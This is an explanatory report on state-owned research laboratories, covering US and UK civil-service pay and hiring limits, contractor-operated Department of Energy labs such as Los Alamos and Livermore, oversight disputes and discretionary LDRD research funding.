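# Government-Owned Laboratories as a Lasting Source of Technical Expertise for the State

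## Why states keep their own laboratories, and the legal forms they take

A government laboratory is a research establishment that a state owns and funds to retain access to certain technical work and the people who can do it. These laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, keep national measurement standards, test military equipment and run particle accelerators. Some employ civil servants. At others, the state owns the buildings and sets the mission, while a university, company or nonprofit employs the scientists.

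The United States funds a great deal of research both by its agencies' own staff and at contractor-run centres. The federal government reported committing $150.9 billion to research and development in fiscal 2020, of which 28.1% went to work by agency staff, 10.2% to contractor-run centres and 30.8% to industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). The contractor-run centres date from the Second World War, when Washington needed scientists and engineers for the atomic bomb and many people thought the government too rigid an employer to attract them.

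Since before nuclear weapons existed, states have bought, regulated and depended on technology that other people make. A state needs to be able to tell whether a radar meets its specification, whether a warhead will still work after decades in storage, or whether a new AI model is as safe as its developer claims. The seller usually knows most about the product and has the least reason to disclose its faults, so the state wants experts of its own. But its own rules restrict whom it may hire and what it may pay them. Legislators wrote those rules to prevent patronage and protect public money, and the rules work tolerably for large numbers of ordinary posts but badly for a few hundred scarce specialists.

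### American pay and hiring rules

Many American federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a national pay scale of fifteen grades with ten steps in each. In the Washington area the 2026 rates run from $30,249 to $197,200, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. The top figure is a legal ceiling, tied to level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the president's senior appointees. In grade 15, the highest, step 1 pays $169,279 and each further step adds about $5,640 until step 6 reaches the ceiling, so steps 6 to 10 all pay the same. Without the ceiling, step 10 would pay roughly $220,000, so the longest-serving people in the grade lose some $23,000 a year.

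Higher salaries go mostly to managers. The White House (2025) let members of the Senior Executive Service earn up to $228,000 in 2026 in agencies with a certified appraisal system, and a cabinet secretary gets $253,100. Some agencies have replaced the fifteen grades with a few wide pay bands, which gives managers more discretion over starting pay but does not by itself raise the maximum. At the Department of Commerce, which houses the government's AI testing centre, the top band for professionals stops at the same $197,200 (*Standard Pay Tables*, 2026).

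Money is half of the difficulty, and the procedure for filling "competitive service" posts is the other half. About 1.2 million people held such posts in September 2024. Congress created the competitive service in 1883 to stop jobs from going to political friends. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the steps. The agency analyses the job, or confirms an old analysis, to determine the duties and the skills they need. It then posts a vacancy notice, with eighteen prescribed items of information, on the government's jobs website. When the notice closes, human resources staff remove applicants who are legally ineligible (most posts require US citizenship), then those who are unqualified, and rank the rest. Only then does a hiring manager read applications, hold interviews and make an offer.

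Until 2025 many agencies ranked applicants largely by questionnaires on which applicants scored themselves, often from one to five. A strong but modest scientist could lose to a weak, immodest one. Agencies must now use at least one technical or alternative assessment for every hire. They must also rank by the "rule of many", under which an agency sets a passing score and managers choose among the candidates above it. *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate Ranking* (Hinton, 2026) presented this as a replacement for the "outdated" rule of three, which had confined managers to the top three names. These changes probably help agencies hire specialists, but others from the same year probably don't. Notices for all but the lowest grades must carry four essay questions, including one on how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders, and a committee in each agency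 must approve filling every vacancy.

The average hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, and the target for 2026 and 2027 is 80, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). Agencies have alternatives to the full procedure, such as direct-hire authorities and the excepted service, which has its own selection standards. Much of the difference between American laboratories is in how many of these alternatives they have obtained.

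### British pay and hiring rules

Under Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, *Part 1 The civil service*, selection for the civil service "must be on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, interprets the rule, audits departments and chairs most senior competitions. The openness has limits in practice. In the year to March 2025, commissioners chaired 166 competitions with 11,744 applicants, and 74% of the people appointed were already civil servants (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Twelve of the competitions found no suitable candidate.

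Departments can also appoint by exception. The Civil Service Commission allows ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and "highly specialist skills", and 4,498 of the 60,544 people who joined or moved within the service that year were appointed this way. Owen, the commission's chief executive, explains the use of exceptions for AI in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* by saying that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit in this field". But exceptions are a poor way to build a lasting body of experts, because the department has to justify why open competition would not work and why nobody already in the service could do the job. The commission must also approve exceptional appointments at £97,000 or above, fixed terms of more than two years, and a second exception for the same person within twelve months.

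Departments set pay for staff below the Senior Civil Service, within limits published each year by the Cabinet Office, the ministry responsible for managing the civil service. The *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) allows a department's pay awards to add at most 3.5% to its pay bill. The department can give some staff more and others less, but it may not introduce automatic raises for time served. If it wants to exceed the limit because it is losing specialists, it must show the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, with data, that the problem is exceptional and severely endangers its services, and it must find savings that cover the cost in the medium term. Officials can approve cases covering fewer than 500 staff if the extra is under one percentage point, but that is far too little for experts whose market salary is double their present one.

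A separate framework usefully provides allowances for digital, data and cyber roles that are hard to fill, and their cost falls outside the 3.5%. In other roles, specialists who get better at their jobs have no entitlement to more pay for it, and the obvious ways to get a raise are to be promoted, often into management, or to leave. The senior officials' union, the FDA, complained in *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome* of a "lack of meaningful change for two decades" on progression for the grades below the top.

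### The legal forms

How far a laboratory escapes these rules depends on its legal form. A government-owned, government-operated laboratory (GOGO) escapes them least, because its staff are state employees and civil-service law applies unless the legislature has granted an exemption. Higinbotham (2024) notes in *Whirlwind overview of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a talk at a Department of Energy laboratory, that most American federal laboratories are of this type. The Department of Energy is the main exception, with contractors operating sixteen of its seventeen laboratories.

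In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state owns the site and sets the mission, while a company, university or nonprofit runs the laboratory and employs the staff. Because the scientists are not federal employees, federal limits on pay and hiring mostly do not apply. The scientists can also consult for industry and take part in start-ups that use the laboratory's technology. This helps with recruitment but can create a conflict of interest if the laboratory has to judge the same industry.

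Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a status under American procurement rules that overlaps with contractor operation but is not the same. The operator works under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency to meet a research need that neither the agency nor the market can meet as well. In 2021, 12 agencies sponsored 42 FFRDCs, of which 27 were research laboratories, ten did studies and analysis, and five did systems engineering. The Congressional Research Service describes them all as government-owned, though some of the study centres, such as those of the RAND Corporation, work from the operator's own offices. An agreement lasts up to five years, and after a review the agency can renew it for up to five more, with no limit on the number of renewals. The agreements are deliberately long because good people are more likely to join an organisation they expect to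 last.

The British forms differ mainly in how directly they answer to a minister. An executive agency has its own management and publishes its own accounts, but it is legally part of a ministry and its staff are civil servants. Ministers can create one by administrative action, without an Act of Parliament. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence, which is both its owner and its main customer. Dstl recovers its operating costs by charging the ministry and other clients for work (Dstl, 2025).

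A non-departmental public body (NDPB) is further removed from the ministry. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies* (2006) traces the name to a 1980 report by Sir Leo Pliatsky. An NDPB normally has its own legal personality, and a minister appoints its chair and usually the rest of its non-executive board. Its staff are public servants but not civil servants, so the statutory rule on open competition does not apply to their recruitment. The annual pay limits do apply, unless the government has approved a separate arrangement. A laboratory that moves from a ministry to an NDPB therefore gains more freedom over hiring than over pay.

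Continental Europe has public-law research establishments, which have their own legal personality under public law. The best-known is the CNRS, France's national research organisation.

| Form | Who owns the site | Who employs the staff | Who sets pay | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOGO | The state | The state | Civil-service law, with special authority at some laboratories | The parent agency or the legislature |
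| GOCO | The state | The contractor | The contractor, within what the agency agrees to reimburse | The agency, which can instead replace the contractor and keep the laboratory |
| FFRDC | Usually the state, sometimes the operator | The operator | The operator, within the terms of its agreement | The sponsoring agency, by ending its sponsorship |
| Executive agency | The ministry | The ministry, as civil servants | The chief executive, within annual civil-service limits | Ministers, with Treasury and Cabinet Office approval |
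| NDPB | The body or its ministry | The body, as public servants | The body, usually within the same annual limits | Ministers, with legislation where a statute created it |
| Public-law establishment | The establishment or the state | The establishment | Varies by country; national scales at the CNRS | The state, by law or decree |

### The intelligent customer

State laboratories are meant to make the government what British officials call an "intelligent customer", one with enough expertise of its own to specify, buy and judge technical work that others do. The UK government's spending rules, *Criteria for the science and technology procurement*, treat "intelligent customer" as an example of a capability worth paying to sustain. Dstl is the clearest example. It moved into the Ministry of Defence's procurement group in April 2025 so that its scientists could help the ministry buy the right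 equipment at a sensible price. By its own account, Dstl had shaped around 80% of the papers behind that year's Strategic Defence Review.

Instead of running a laboratory, a government could keep a few good advisers and buy the rest of its expertise from universities and consultants. Britain and the United States both prefer this by default. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* makes any new public body a last resort, and an American agency may set up an FFRDC only after it has ruled out the existing alternatives. The case for a laboratory rests on the claim that people who stop doing technical work gradually lose the ability to judge it. If that is right, a few advisers will become less useful over time. The claim may hold only in some fields, in which case laboratories are worth their cost only there.

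Contractor operation also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Before an agency sets up an FFRDC, it must have the expertise to review the centre's performance. The reviewers are federal employees, hired and paid under the rules that contractor operation was meant to avoid. An agency can have excellent scientists in its laboratory and still be unable to tell whether the laboratory is doing a good job.

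### Measures for comparing laboratories

The arrangements can be compared on hiring speed, pay, staff retention, independence from sellers, state control, and survival through changes of budget and government.

The American average of 101 days to hire is a baseline to compare with the time rival employers take to hire the same people. The pay ceiling is more informative than average pay, because the people a laboratory can least replace are near the top of its scale. Retention figures need some care, because low turnover can mean that scientists are contented or that they have nowhere else to go, and a body that recruits on two-year exceptions will have high turnover whatever its staff think of it.

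Independence from sellers means that the people who judge a product have no stake in its sale. FFRDCs have the most explicit rules on this. In return for access to sensitive government and company data, they must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. This ban does not cover the parent organisation, which leaves a sizeable gap when the parent is a company. State control depends on whether officials can redirect the work, see the results and stop it. An executive agency's chief executive answers directly to a minister, while an NDPB has a board between its chief executive and the minister. More control is not always better, because advice loses much of its value if the minister who receives it can also shape it.

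The formal descriptions are most misleading about survival. The Cabinet Office lists the duration of an executive agency as "permanent", but its *Executive Agencies* allows ministers to dissolve one with the agreement of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office and a written statement to Parliament. American civil servants had a reputation for job security until 2025, when a hiring freeze began on the president's first day. OPM expected about 317,000 federal employees to leave that year, more than 90% of them through voluntary programmes and ordinary attrition. A freeze on federal posts does not apply to a contractor's staff, although a budget cut does affect them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the Department of Energy's contractor-run sites, was still operating in 2021 under a contract that dated from 1964.

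## The US Department of Energy laboratories: owned by the state, run by contractors

Contracts as old as Pacific Northwest's are not unusual at the Department of Energy. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 to 2006, and it has a share in the company that took over in 2018. The arrangement began as a wartime measure. According to the Department of Energy, the Army's Manhattan Engineer District, which built the bomb, contracted with outside organisations to get the scientists it needed.

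Congress kept contractor management after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which could hire outside managers for government-owned plants to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry". The Department of Energy later inherited the commission's laboratories and their contracts.

Contractors now run sixteen of the department's seventeen laboratories, partly because the oldest ones started that way and later ones copied them. The exception, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, grew out of federal coal and petroleum research stations and still employs civil servants. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* also argues that contractors attract leading scientists who "likely would not work for a Government laboratory", and it points to 62 Nobel laureates. The Nobel count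 doesn't prove much, since civil servants at the National Institutes of Health have won Nobel prizes too. The evidence on hiring and turnover is more useful, but still patchy after eighty years.

### How the contract works

The department usually signs a laboratory's management and operating contract with a company that exists only to run that laboratory. For example, the University of Chicago formed UChicago Argonne to run Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The owners of such a company may be universities, nonprofits, engineering firms or a mixture. For the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, Livermore in California), the department acts through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency inside the department.

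The government decides what it wants done and pays for it, and the contractor decides how to do it. The DOE Lab Commission (2015), a nine-member panel that reviewed the laboratories for Congress, called the government's part the "what". In practice the department also sets detailed requirements for safety, security and accounting, and most disputes between the department and its contractors are about how far those requirements should limit the contractors' choice of methods.

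The company employs the laboratory's staff, so they are not federal employees. The department reimburses the company for the salaries, equipment and subcontractor costs that it considers allowable. The company has its own salary structure, but each year it proposes a budget for raises, usually with surveys of what comparable employers pay, and a federal contracting officer approves or trims it. The department separately approves the pay of the director and other top managers. Congress also limits how much of any one person's pay the government will reimburse. It set the limit at $487,000 in 2013 and indexed it. Even the original figure is about two and a half times the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200.

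This is much more freedom than a civil-service laboratory has, but the laboratories are still not independent of the department. In 2010 the department extended the civil service's two-year pay freeze to its contractors' staff. People at the weapons laboratories said the freeze had made recruiting slightly harder, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013).

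The department pays the contractor a fee on top of costs. Fees average less than 3.5% of operating costs across the contractor-run laboratories, and less than 1% at the ten that the department's Office of Science oversees. Part of the fee is fixed and part depends on a yearly grade. Around 2011, Sandia's contractor received a fixed fee of about $16 million and could earn another $9 million to $10 million. At Los Alamos, the fixed part was about $22 million and the variable part was up to $52 million, according to the National Academies' *Selected Supporting Information*, an appendix to the same study.

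Federal staff grade the contractor. For Livermore's evaluation in fiscal 2008, NNSA made specialists and managers in its local site office responsible for judging the contractor independently, using programme reviews, customers' feedback and comments from headquarters. The contractor received $37.7 million of a possible $53.7 million that year. This was partly because of a disastrous security test that April, according to *Livermore Lab Has to Pay for Safety and Security Problems*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

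A 30% cut like that is rare. Between 2006 and 2016 the department's contractors earned a median of 94% of the variable fee, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The contractor at Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee, earned 57% of its variable fee, or $43.9 million, for the year after protesters broke into the site, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4*. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013), a review that Congress asked for, recommended abolishing award fees because they were so small, and contractors so likely to get them, that they did little to motivate anyone. In 2022 an internal NNSA panel wanted to abolish them at the weapons sites for almost the opposite reason. It thought paying contractors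 to complete a yearly list of milestones could put their profits in conflict with national security, according to Leone in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 41*.

The stronger incentive is probably the contract. Good grades can earn extensions of up to 15 years, and repeated bad grades can lead the department to open the contract to competition. The winner takes over the site, the equipment and the staff, most of whom keep doing the same work for a new employer. The department keeps some old obligations. When Los Alamos changed hands, for example, it remained liable for the pensions that staff had already earned under the University of California.

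The department lists the ability to "swap out" a contractor without wholesale disruption as one of the model's main advantages. But few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory. In fiscal 2015, about half of the department's spending on these contracts went to contracts that it had awarded without competition or that had drawn only one offer, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09*. When the department replaced the contractors at Los Alamos and Livermore, the disruption was considerable.

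### Los Alamos and Livermore change hands

The University of California had managed Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore since their founding. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2004) described continuing "mission support challenges" at the two laboratories, which had a combined budget of $2.3 billion. Los Alamos suspended operations that year after a laser accident partly blinded a student and staff mishandled classified information. From fiscal 2003 to 2005 it had 16 accidents serious enough to investigate, some involving exposure to radiation. The department decided to open the Los Alamos contract to competition, and in 2004 Congress required competition for both contracts.

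The university kept a role by forming a partnership with three engineering and nuclear companies, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS, which took over Los Alamos in 2006. The same four partners and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, took over Livermore on 1 October 2007. But profit-making companies now owned much of both operators, and the staff worked for private companies instead of a public university.

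This was expensive. The university's fee had been under $10 million a year for each laboratory, and NNSA told the National Research Council that it had raised the fee considerably to attract industrial bidders. As a public body the university had also been exempt from New Mexico's gross receipts tax, which the new company had to pay. The National Academies' estimates of the yearly increases are rough:

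| Extra yearly cost to the laboratory's budget | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $40–50 million | $30 million |
| State and local taxes | $65 million | $2 million less than before |
| Pension contributions | $30 million | $30 million |
| Health care | not listed | $10 million |
| Total | about $140 million | about $70 million |

In fiscal 2010 the department gave Los Alamos about $1.68 billion for work involving science and engineering and gave Livermore $1.15 billion, so the increases were about 8% and 6% of that funding. The net cost to taxpayers was lower, because the government saved money on contributions to the university's pension system and nearly half of the increase at Los Alamos went to state and local government. But the laboratories received none of those savings and had to cover the increases from the same budgets that paid for research.

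Livermore ran short of money almost at once, with a gap of $280 million in fiscal 2008. The staff blog post *living in fantasy world* (LLNL The True Story, 2008) attributes the gap to a $100 million funding cut by Congress, $50 million in inflation, $85 million in added taxes and benefits under the new contract, and $45 million in higher fees and management expenses. The laboratory cut 550 people in January 2008 and announced in March that it would cut 750 more. Then 215 people took a buyout and 440 were laid off, according to The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper at the University of California.

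It is hard to tell how much of this the contract caused. Lobsenz reported that Livermore's director, George Miller, told senators the private company had to pay taxes from which the university had been exempt, but the National Academies' figures show taxes at Livermore falling slightly. Miller put the extra overhead at $130 million and the council put it at $70 million, so the new contract accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the shortfall. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) reported saving roughly $75 million on support activities in 2008 under the new management. If that figure is right, the savings would offset all of the council's estimate, though not soon enough to prevent the layoffs.

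Many staff thought that the profit motive was also damaging the science. The council repeatedly asked for examples of managers bending scientific decisions to earn a larger fee, but nobody supplied one. It also noticed that all three weapons laboratories, including Sandia, shared many of the worst problems. Sandia had kept the same contractor since 1993, so it is the closest thing to a control group, and its problems suggest that the new contracts were not the main problem.

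Publication counts are a crude measure, but they don't show an effect of the contracts either. Livermore's journal articles fell 30%, from 1,296 in 2005 to 910 in 2010, but the decline began before the new contractor arrived. Los Alamos, whose costs rose more, published more papers in fiscal 2011 than in any year since 2006.

The new management at Los Alamos clearly failed on safety, which was a large part of why the department had wanted a change. In 2013 the laboratory suspended work at its plutonium facility after staff broke nuclear safety rules, in one case by putting plutonium rods dangerously close together. Outside reviewers found that about 300 of the facility's roughly 400 criticality evaluations, which assess the risk of an accidental chain reaction, did not comply with requirements. In 2014 a waste drum that Los Alamos workers had packed with the wrong absorbent exploded in an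 underground repository elsewhere in New Mexico and released a small amount of radiation. Neither the plutonium facility nor the repository resumed operations until 2017.

NNSA was slow to use its main sanction. It had granted the contractors at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore extensions whose requirements they had not met, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO Raises Questions About Award Term Exceptions for LANL, LLNL Contractors* (2014). NNSA revoked the Los Alamos contractor's earlier extensions and held a new competition only after the contractor had failed to earn an extension for the fourth year in a row. The contract ended in 2018, eight years earlier than it might have.

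The winner, Triad National Security, has no for-profit owners. It belongs to Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, so the University of California has been part of every operator of Los Alamos. Triad's fixed fee is 1% of estimated costs, and it can earn up to 1.275% more for performance. GAO gives the previous contractor's rates as 2% and 0.5%, which means most of its fee was fixed. The National Research Council found in 2011 that 70% of the fee depended on performance, so NNSA presumably changed the split after that.

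NNSA expected the new fee to save $76.1 million over ten years, about 0.3% of the contract's $24 billion cost. GAO calculated that it saved $35.1 million in the first three years, while the transition cost $12.4 million. Some of the saving came from Triad earning less than its full fee, because more of the fee depended on performance and its grades ranged from 66.3% to 88%. Federal officials thought Triad handled safety better than its predecessor had, and by 2022 it had nearly cleared the backlog of faulty criticality evaluations. But staff had also flooded a plutonium vault by not following procedures, and in 2021 metal shards caught fire in a waste drum because Triad had not considered the possible chemical reactions. Changing the contractor seems to have changed the laboratory's habits only slowly, as one would expect when nearly all the staff stay.

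### Pay, hiring and turnover

Laboratory staff generally earn more than civil servants and less than people with the same skills in industry. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, interviewed current and former staff of seven laboratories, as well as operators and recruiters. Many of them described the laboratories as a "happy medium", with better pay than the government and better hours and job security than the private sector. They also valued the research, the freedom to pursue their interests, and entrepreneurial leave, which lets a scientist join or start a company and later return to the laboratory. LDRD, the share of the budget that a laboratory spends on research it chooses, helps attract and keep staff for similar reasons.

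Pensions used to be a large part of what the laboratories offered their staff, but interviewees said that changes in how the laboratories negotiate with their operators had weakened pensions across the laboratories. At Los Alamos and Livermore this happened abruptly, when staff stopped being university employees. A pension that rewards long service is worth most to the people a laboratory has spent years training, so weakening it probably does more harm than the lost cash value suggests.

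Turnover is nevertheless low. A senior scientist at Los Alamos told the National Research Council that about 4% of staff left each year, and a Livermore manager thought that turnover there had peaked at about 5% after the layoffs. At Los Alamos, voluntary departures ran above 7.5% a year for most of 2019, which Triad attributed partly to the change of contractor. They stayed below that level throughout 2020 and for most of 2021, and about half were retirements. Low turnover is weak evidence that the laboratories can compete for staff, because some specialists, such as those who work on plutonium, have few other employers to go to. A better test is whether the laboratories can recruit people whom industry also wants. Even before the current demand for AI researchers, Livermore's recruiters of computing specialists told the council that the share of candidates accepting their offers had fallen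 from 98% to 80%, and some staff named Google as a competitor.

Recruitment has become harder in other ways too. A recruiter at Sandia said that advertisements that once drew 40 applicants might now draw 10 or 12, many of whom already had some connection to a national laboratory, and partly blamed a shortage of US citizens with the right training. Los Alamos is remote, and NNSA officials told GAO that Triad had used up the local supply of talent and was competing with large technology companies for people in Albuquerque. Security clearances and random drug tests deter some candidates. Triad responded with remote work for hundreds of posts, bonuses for plutonium technicians and criticality specialists, and offices in other towns. Despite these obstacles, its workforce grew by about 1,600 people in three years. In 2025 it planned to provide commuter transport under a new federal authority,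 which contractors at the other seven NNSA sites did not intend to use, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025).

The Federation's interviewees often complained that they lacked the resources to hire quickly, though the Federation collected no figures to compare with the civil service's average hiring time of 101 days. It suggested that Congress give the laboratories direct-hire authority, which is a slightly odd remedy because direct hire is an exemption from federal hiring rules that do not bind contractors. The problem the interviewees described sounds more like a shortage of recruiters and of money to pay for them.

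### The argument about oversight

Reviews over forty years have repeatedly raised complaints about control. One Los Alamos scientist described the old understanding to the National Academies as "You will never get rich in science, but we treat you as adults", and thought this bargain was now badly broken. Taking a laptop home required three or four signatures and a half-page written justification, and attending a physics meeting required five signatures. Three "world-class" scientists in the group had left for such reasons. This is one person's account, and average turnover was low, but a laboratory can lose its best few people without noticeably raising average turnover.

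The council did not accept NNSA's description of its own approach as "eyes on and hands off". It found that the site offices at Los Alamos and Livermore, which had 135 and 106 posts, mainly checked compliance with regulations, and that typically 10% or less of the performance fee depended directly on the quality of the science. Scientists were doing fewer experiments because each one needed so many purchasing and safety approvals.

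The DOE Lab Commission reached a similar view of the whole system. Its *Interim Report* (2015) blamed "broken trust" for the department's habit of controlling individual transactions, and complained that decades of reports had made much the same recommendations to little effect. The commission thought that the Office of Science, with its regular outside reviews, managed its ten laboratories well, and it wanted the other offices to copy it. Political opinion was unusually united. *Turning the Page* (Stepp, Pool and colleagues, 2013) came from three think tanks that agree on little else, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. It recommended that laboratory managers make the decisions and the department judge the results once a year.

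The National Academy of Public Administration was milder. It thought most laboratories were doing their work successfully and that the department's evaluations did hold them to account. It supported a change the department was already making, in which each contractor builds a system for finding and fixing its own problems and federal staff check that system instead of every transaction. But it warned that some of these systems were more mature than others, and that the department should "trust but verify".

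The case for closer oversight comes mostly from accidents and security failures. In July 2012 three peace activists got past the guards at Y-12 and painted slogans on its buildings. In 2015 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee that oversees the department blamed its lighter approach to supervision for both the break-in and the 2014 waste accident. They called the approach "not ready for prime time" in a statement posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog. NNSA's actions suggest that it partly agreed. Its officials told GAO that safety was a key reason for the 2018 competition. NNSA also put a clause on safety culture in the new contract, and later added an objective on preventing operational mishaps to the yearly evaluation.

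The department has defended its management at other times. Curtis, McTague and Cheney replied to critics in 1997 with *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They conceded "much merit in the criticisms" but rejected proposals such as turning the laboratories over to a government-owned corporation, saying that the department's own reforms were demonstrably working. The commission's findings eighteen years later make that claim hard to accept.

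Both sides may be right about Los Alamos. Around 2011 its scientists were collecting signatures to take laptops home, and two years later most of the criticality evaluations at its plutonium facility turned out to be inadequate. The department's many overseers produced plenty of paperwork but missed or tolerated the most dangerous problem on the site. To catch it, they would have needed to understand plutonium handling well enough to see that the evaluations left out earthquakes. That takes expert federal staff, whom the department has to recruit under civil-service rules.

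### The position in 2025 and 2026

Evidence so far from the federal job cuts of 2025 suggests that the contract model protects a laboratory's staff much better than the staff who oversee the laboratory. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island laid off about 20 people in July 2026, partly because of the planned closure of its main particle collider, and kept about 2,950 (MacGowan, 2026, *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*). Argonne's operator has held its contract since 2006 and began another five years on 1 October 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*).

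The department itself fared worse. Under the deferred resignation programme, federal employees could agree to leave and stay on the payroll for some months without working. This cost the department at least $235 million in paid leave in 2025, according to GAO's *DOE Workforce* (November 2026). In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists warned in *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* that the department's activity was recovering without the targeted hiring to support it. Also in July, GAO urged NNSA to analyse its workforce needs fully, as Edwards (2026) reports in *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs, Update ST&E Facility Investment Plans*.

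GAO reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026) that NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War, including a $200 billion effort spread over two decades. But NNSA has lost more federal staff than it gained in its recent hiring, and it has cut back its oversight of how sites secure their nuclear material, according to Newhouse's *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (2026).

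Meanwhile the department has started to do what the reviewers asked. In August 2026 it revised a set of directives on the laboratories' day-to-day operations, citing more than thirty years of recommendations, and promised to keep strong protections for safety and security (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). Scientists will probably welcome the change. But the reviewers wanted better federal judgement as well as fewer rules. The National Academy of Public Administration warned in 2013 that checking a contractor's systems, instead of its transactions, would demand significantly different skills from the department's own staff. The department is now trying to make that shift with fewer staff.

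## Research money that US laboratories may spend as they choose

The Department of Energy's laboratories can't match the pay at large technology companies, but they can offer scientists time and money for their own ideas. The Atomic Energy Commission let its laboratories choose some of their research from the start, partly to keep their best people, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). In 1977 Congress formally allowed the laboratories to spend "a reasonable amount" of their budgets on projects that employees suggested. The department has called the programme laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) since 1991.

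Usually a scientist proposes a project, reviewers and managers rank it against the others, and the laboratory's director makes the final choice, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (2004). Before work starts, the department checks that the project complies with its policy. Most projects last two or three years.

Managers choose many of the research subjects, which limits the freedom of staff. In fiscal 2025, Los Alamos spent 25% of its Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) money on exploratory projects, the main source of money for ideas that come purely from staff. Another 36% went to larger projects, at about $2 million a year each, which have to fit the laboratory's strategy. A further 22% went to "director's initiatives", for which senior leaders choose both the project and the researcher, and reviewers check the quality without a competition. The initiatives had received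 14% a year earlier, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY24 Annual Progress Report*. The increase came from the larger projects' share, and the exploratory share stayed the same. If scientists stay because they can follow their own curiosity, the exploratory money probably matters most for keeping them.

The laboratory raises the money by adding a percentage to the cost of nearly all its work, as part of its overhead. The department's own programmes pay most of it, and other sponsors, such as the Defense Department, pay the rest. In fiscal 2025 those other sponsors accounted for 17% of the costs subject to the charge.

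### The limits Congress has set

Congress has changed the maximum rate five times since it first set one.

| Fiscal year | Maximum rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6% of national security funds | To maintain the laboratories' vitality in defence-related science |
| 2000 | 4% | House appropriators thought the spending lacked visibility and accountability |
| 2001 | 6% | Congress restored the old rate and asked for a yearly account of the spending |
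| 2006 | 8% | LDRD projects had to start paying a share of general overhead |
| 2014 | 6% | Congress gave no reason in the provision |
| 2016 | 5–7% at the three weapons laboratories, 6% elsewhere | Congress gave no reason in the provision, but the new minimum protects the programme from cuts |

The first limit came amid concern about weak controls. GAO's *Energy Management* (1990), an audit of three laboratories, found that the department's order on discretionary research was not clear enough to ensure that the laboratories used the money appropriately.

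Congress raised the ceiling to 8% because it wanted LDRD projects to bear overhead like any other work, which would otherwise have left less money for the research itself. It also told the department not to let the amount left for research at the weapons laboratories fall below 6%. When Congress returned the ceiling to 6% in 2014, laboratories that were still charging overhead to LDRD projects presumably lost real research money. In 2017 Congress told the department to stop contractors from charging general overhead to LDRD, and in December 2022 it permanently banned the practice at the weapons laboratories. A 6% rate without overhead should therefore fund about as much research as an 8% rate with overhead.

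The range for the weapons laboratories is unusual because it includes a minimum. Under the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs*, the energy secretary "shall provide" between 5% and 7% of what the department gives each of them for national security work. Congress has since moved this rule to the part of the code on the armed forces without changing the range, according to PolicyRisk's *Laboratory-directed Research and Development Programs*. Elsewhere the secretary may authorise up to 6%, with no minimum. Money from the Department of Homeland Security must support that department's missions.

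Most laboratories charge much less than the ceiling allows. In fiscal 2025 the rates ranged from 0.74% at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, to 5.92% at Livermore. The three weapons laboratories charged between 5.4% and 6%. Among the others, only the small Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, at 5.90%, came close to the ceiling.

### What a given rate pays for

If a laboratory does $1 billion of chargeable work in a year, excluding LDRD and major construction, and sets a rate of 5%, it raises $50 million for LDRD. A sponsor whose project costs $10 million pays an extra $500,000.

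Los Alamos allows up to $200,000 a year for a project that supports a postdoctoral researcher, a recent PhD on a temporary appointment. At that maximum, $50 million would pay for 250 of these researchers for a year if the laboratory spent it on nothing else. It could instead pay for about 140 exploratory projects at the typical $350,000 a year. Lowering the rate from 5% to 4% would cost the laboratory $10 million, enough to support 50 of those researchers.

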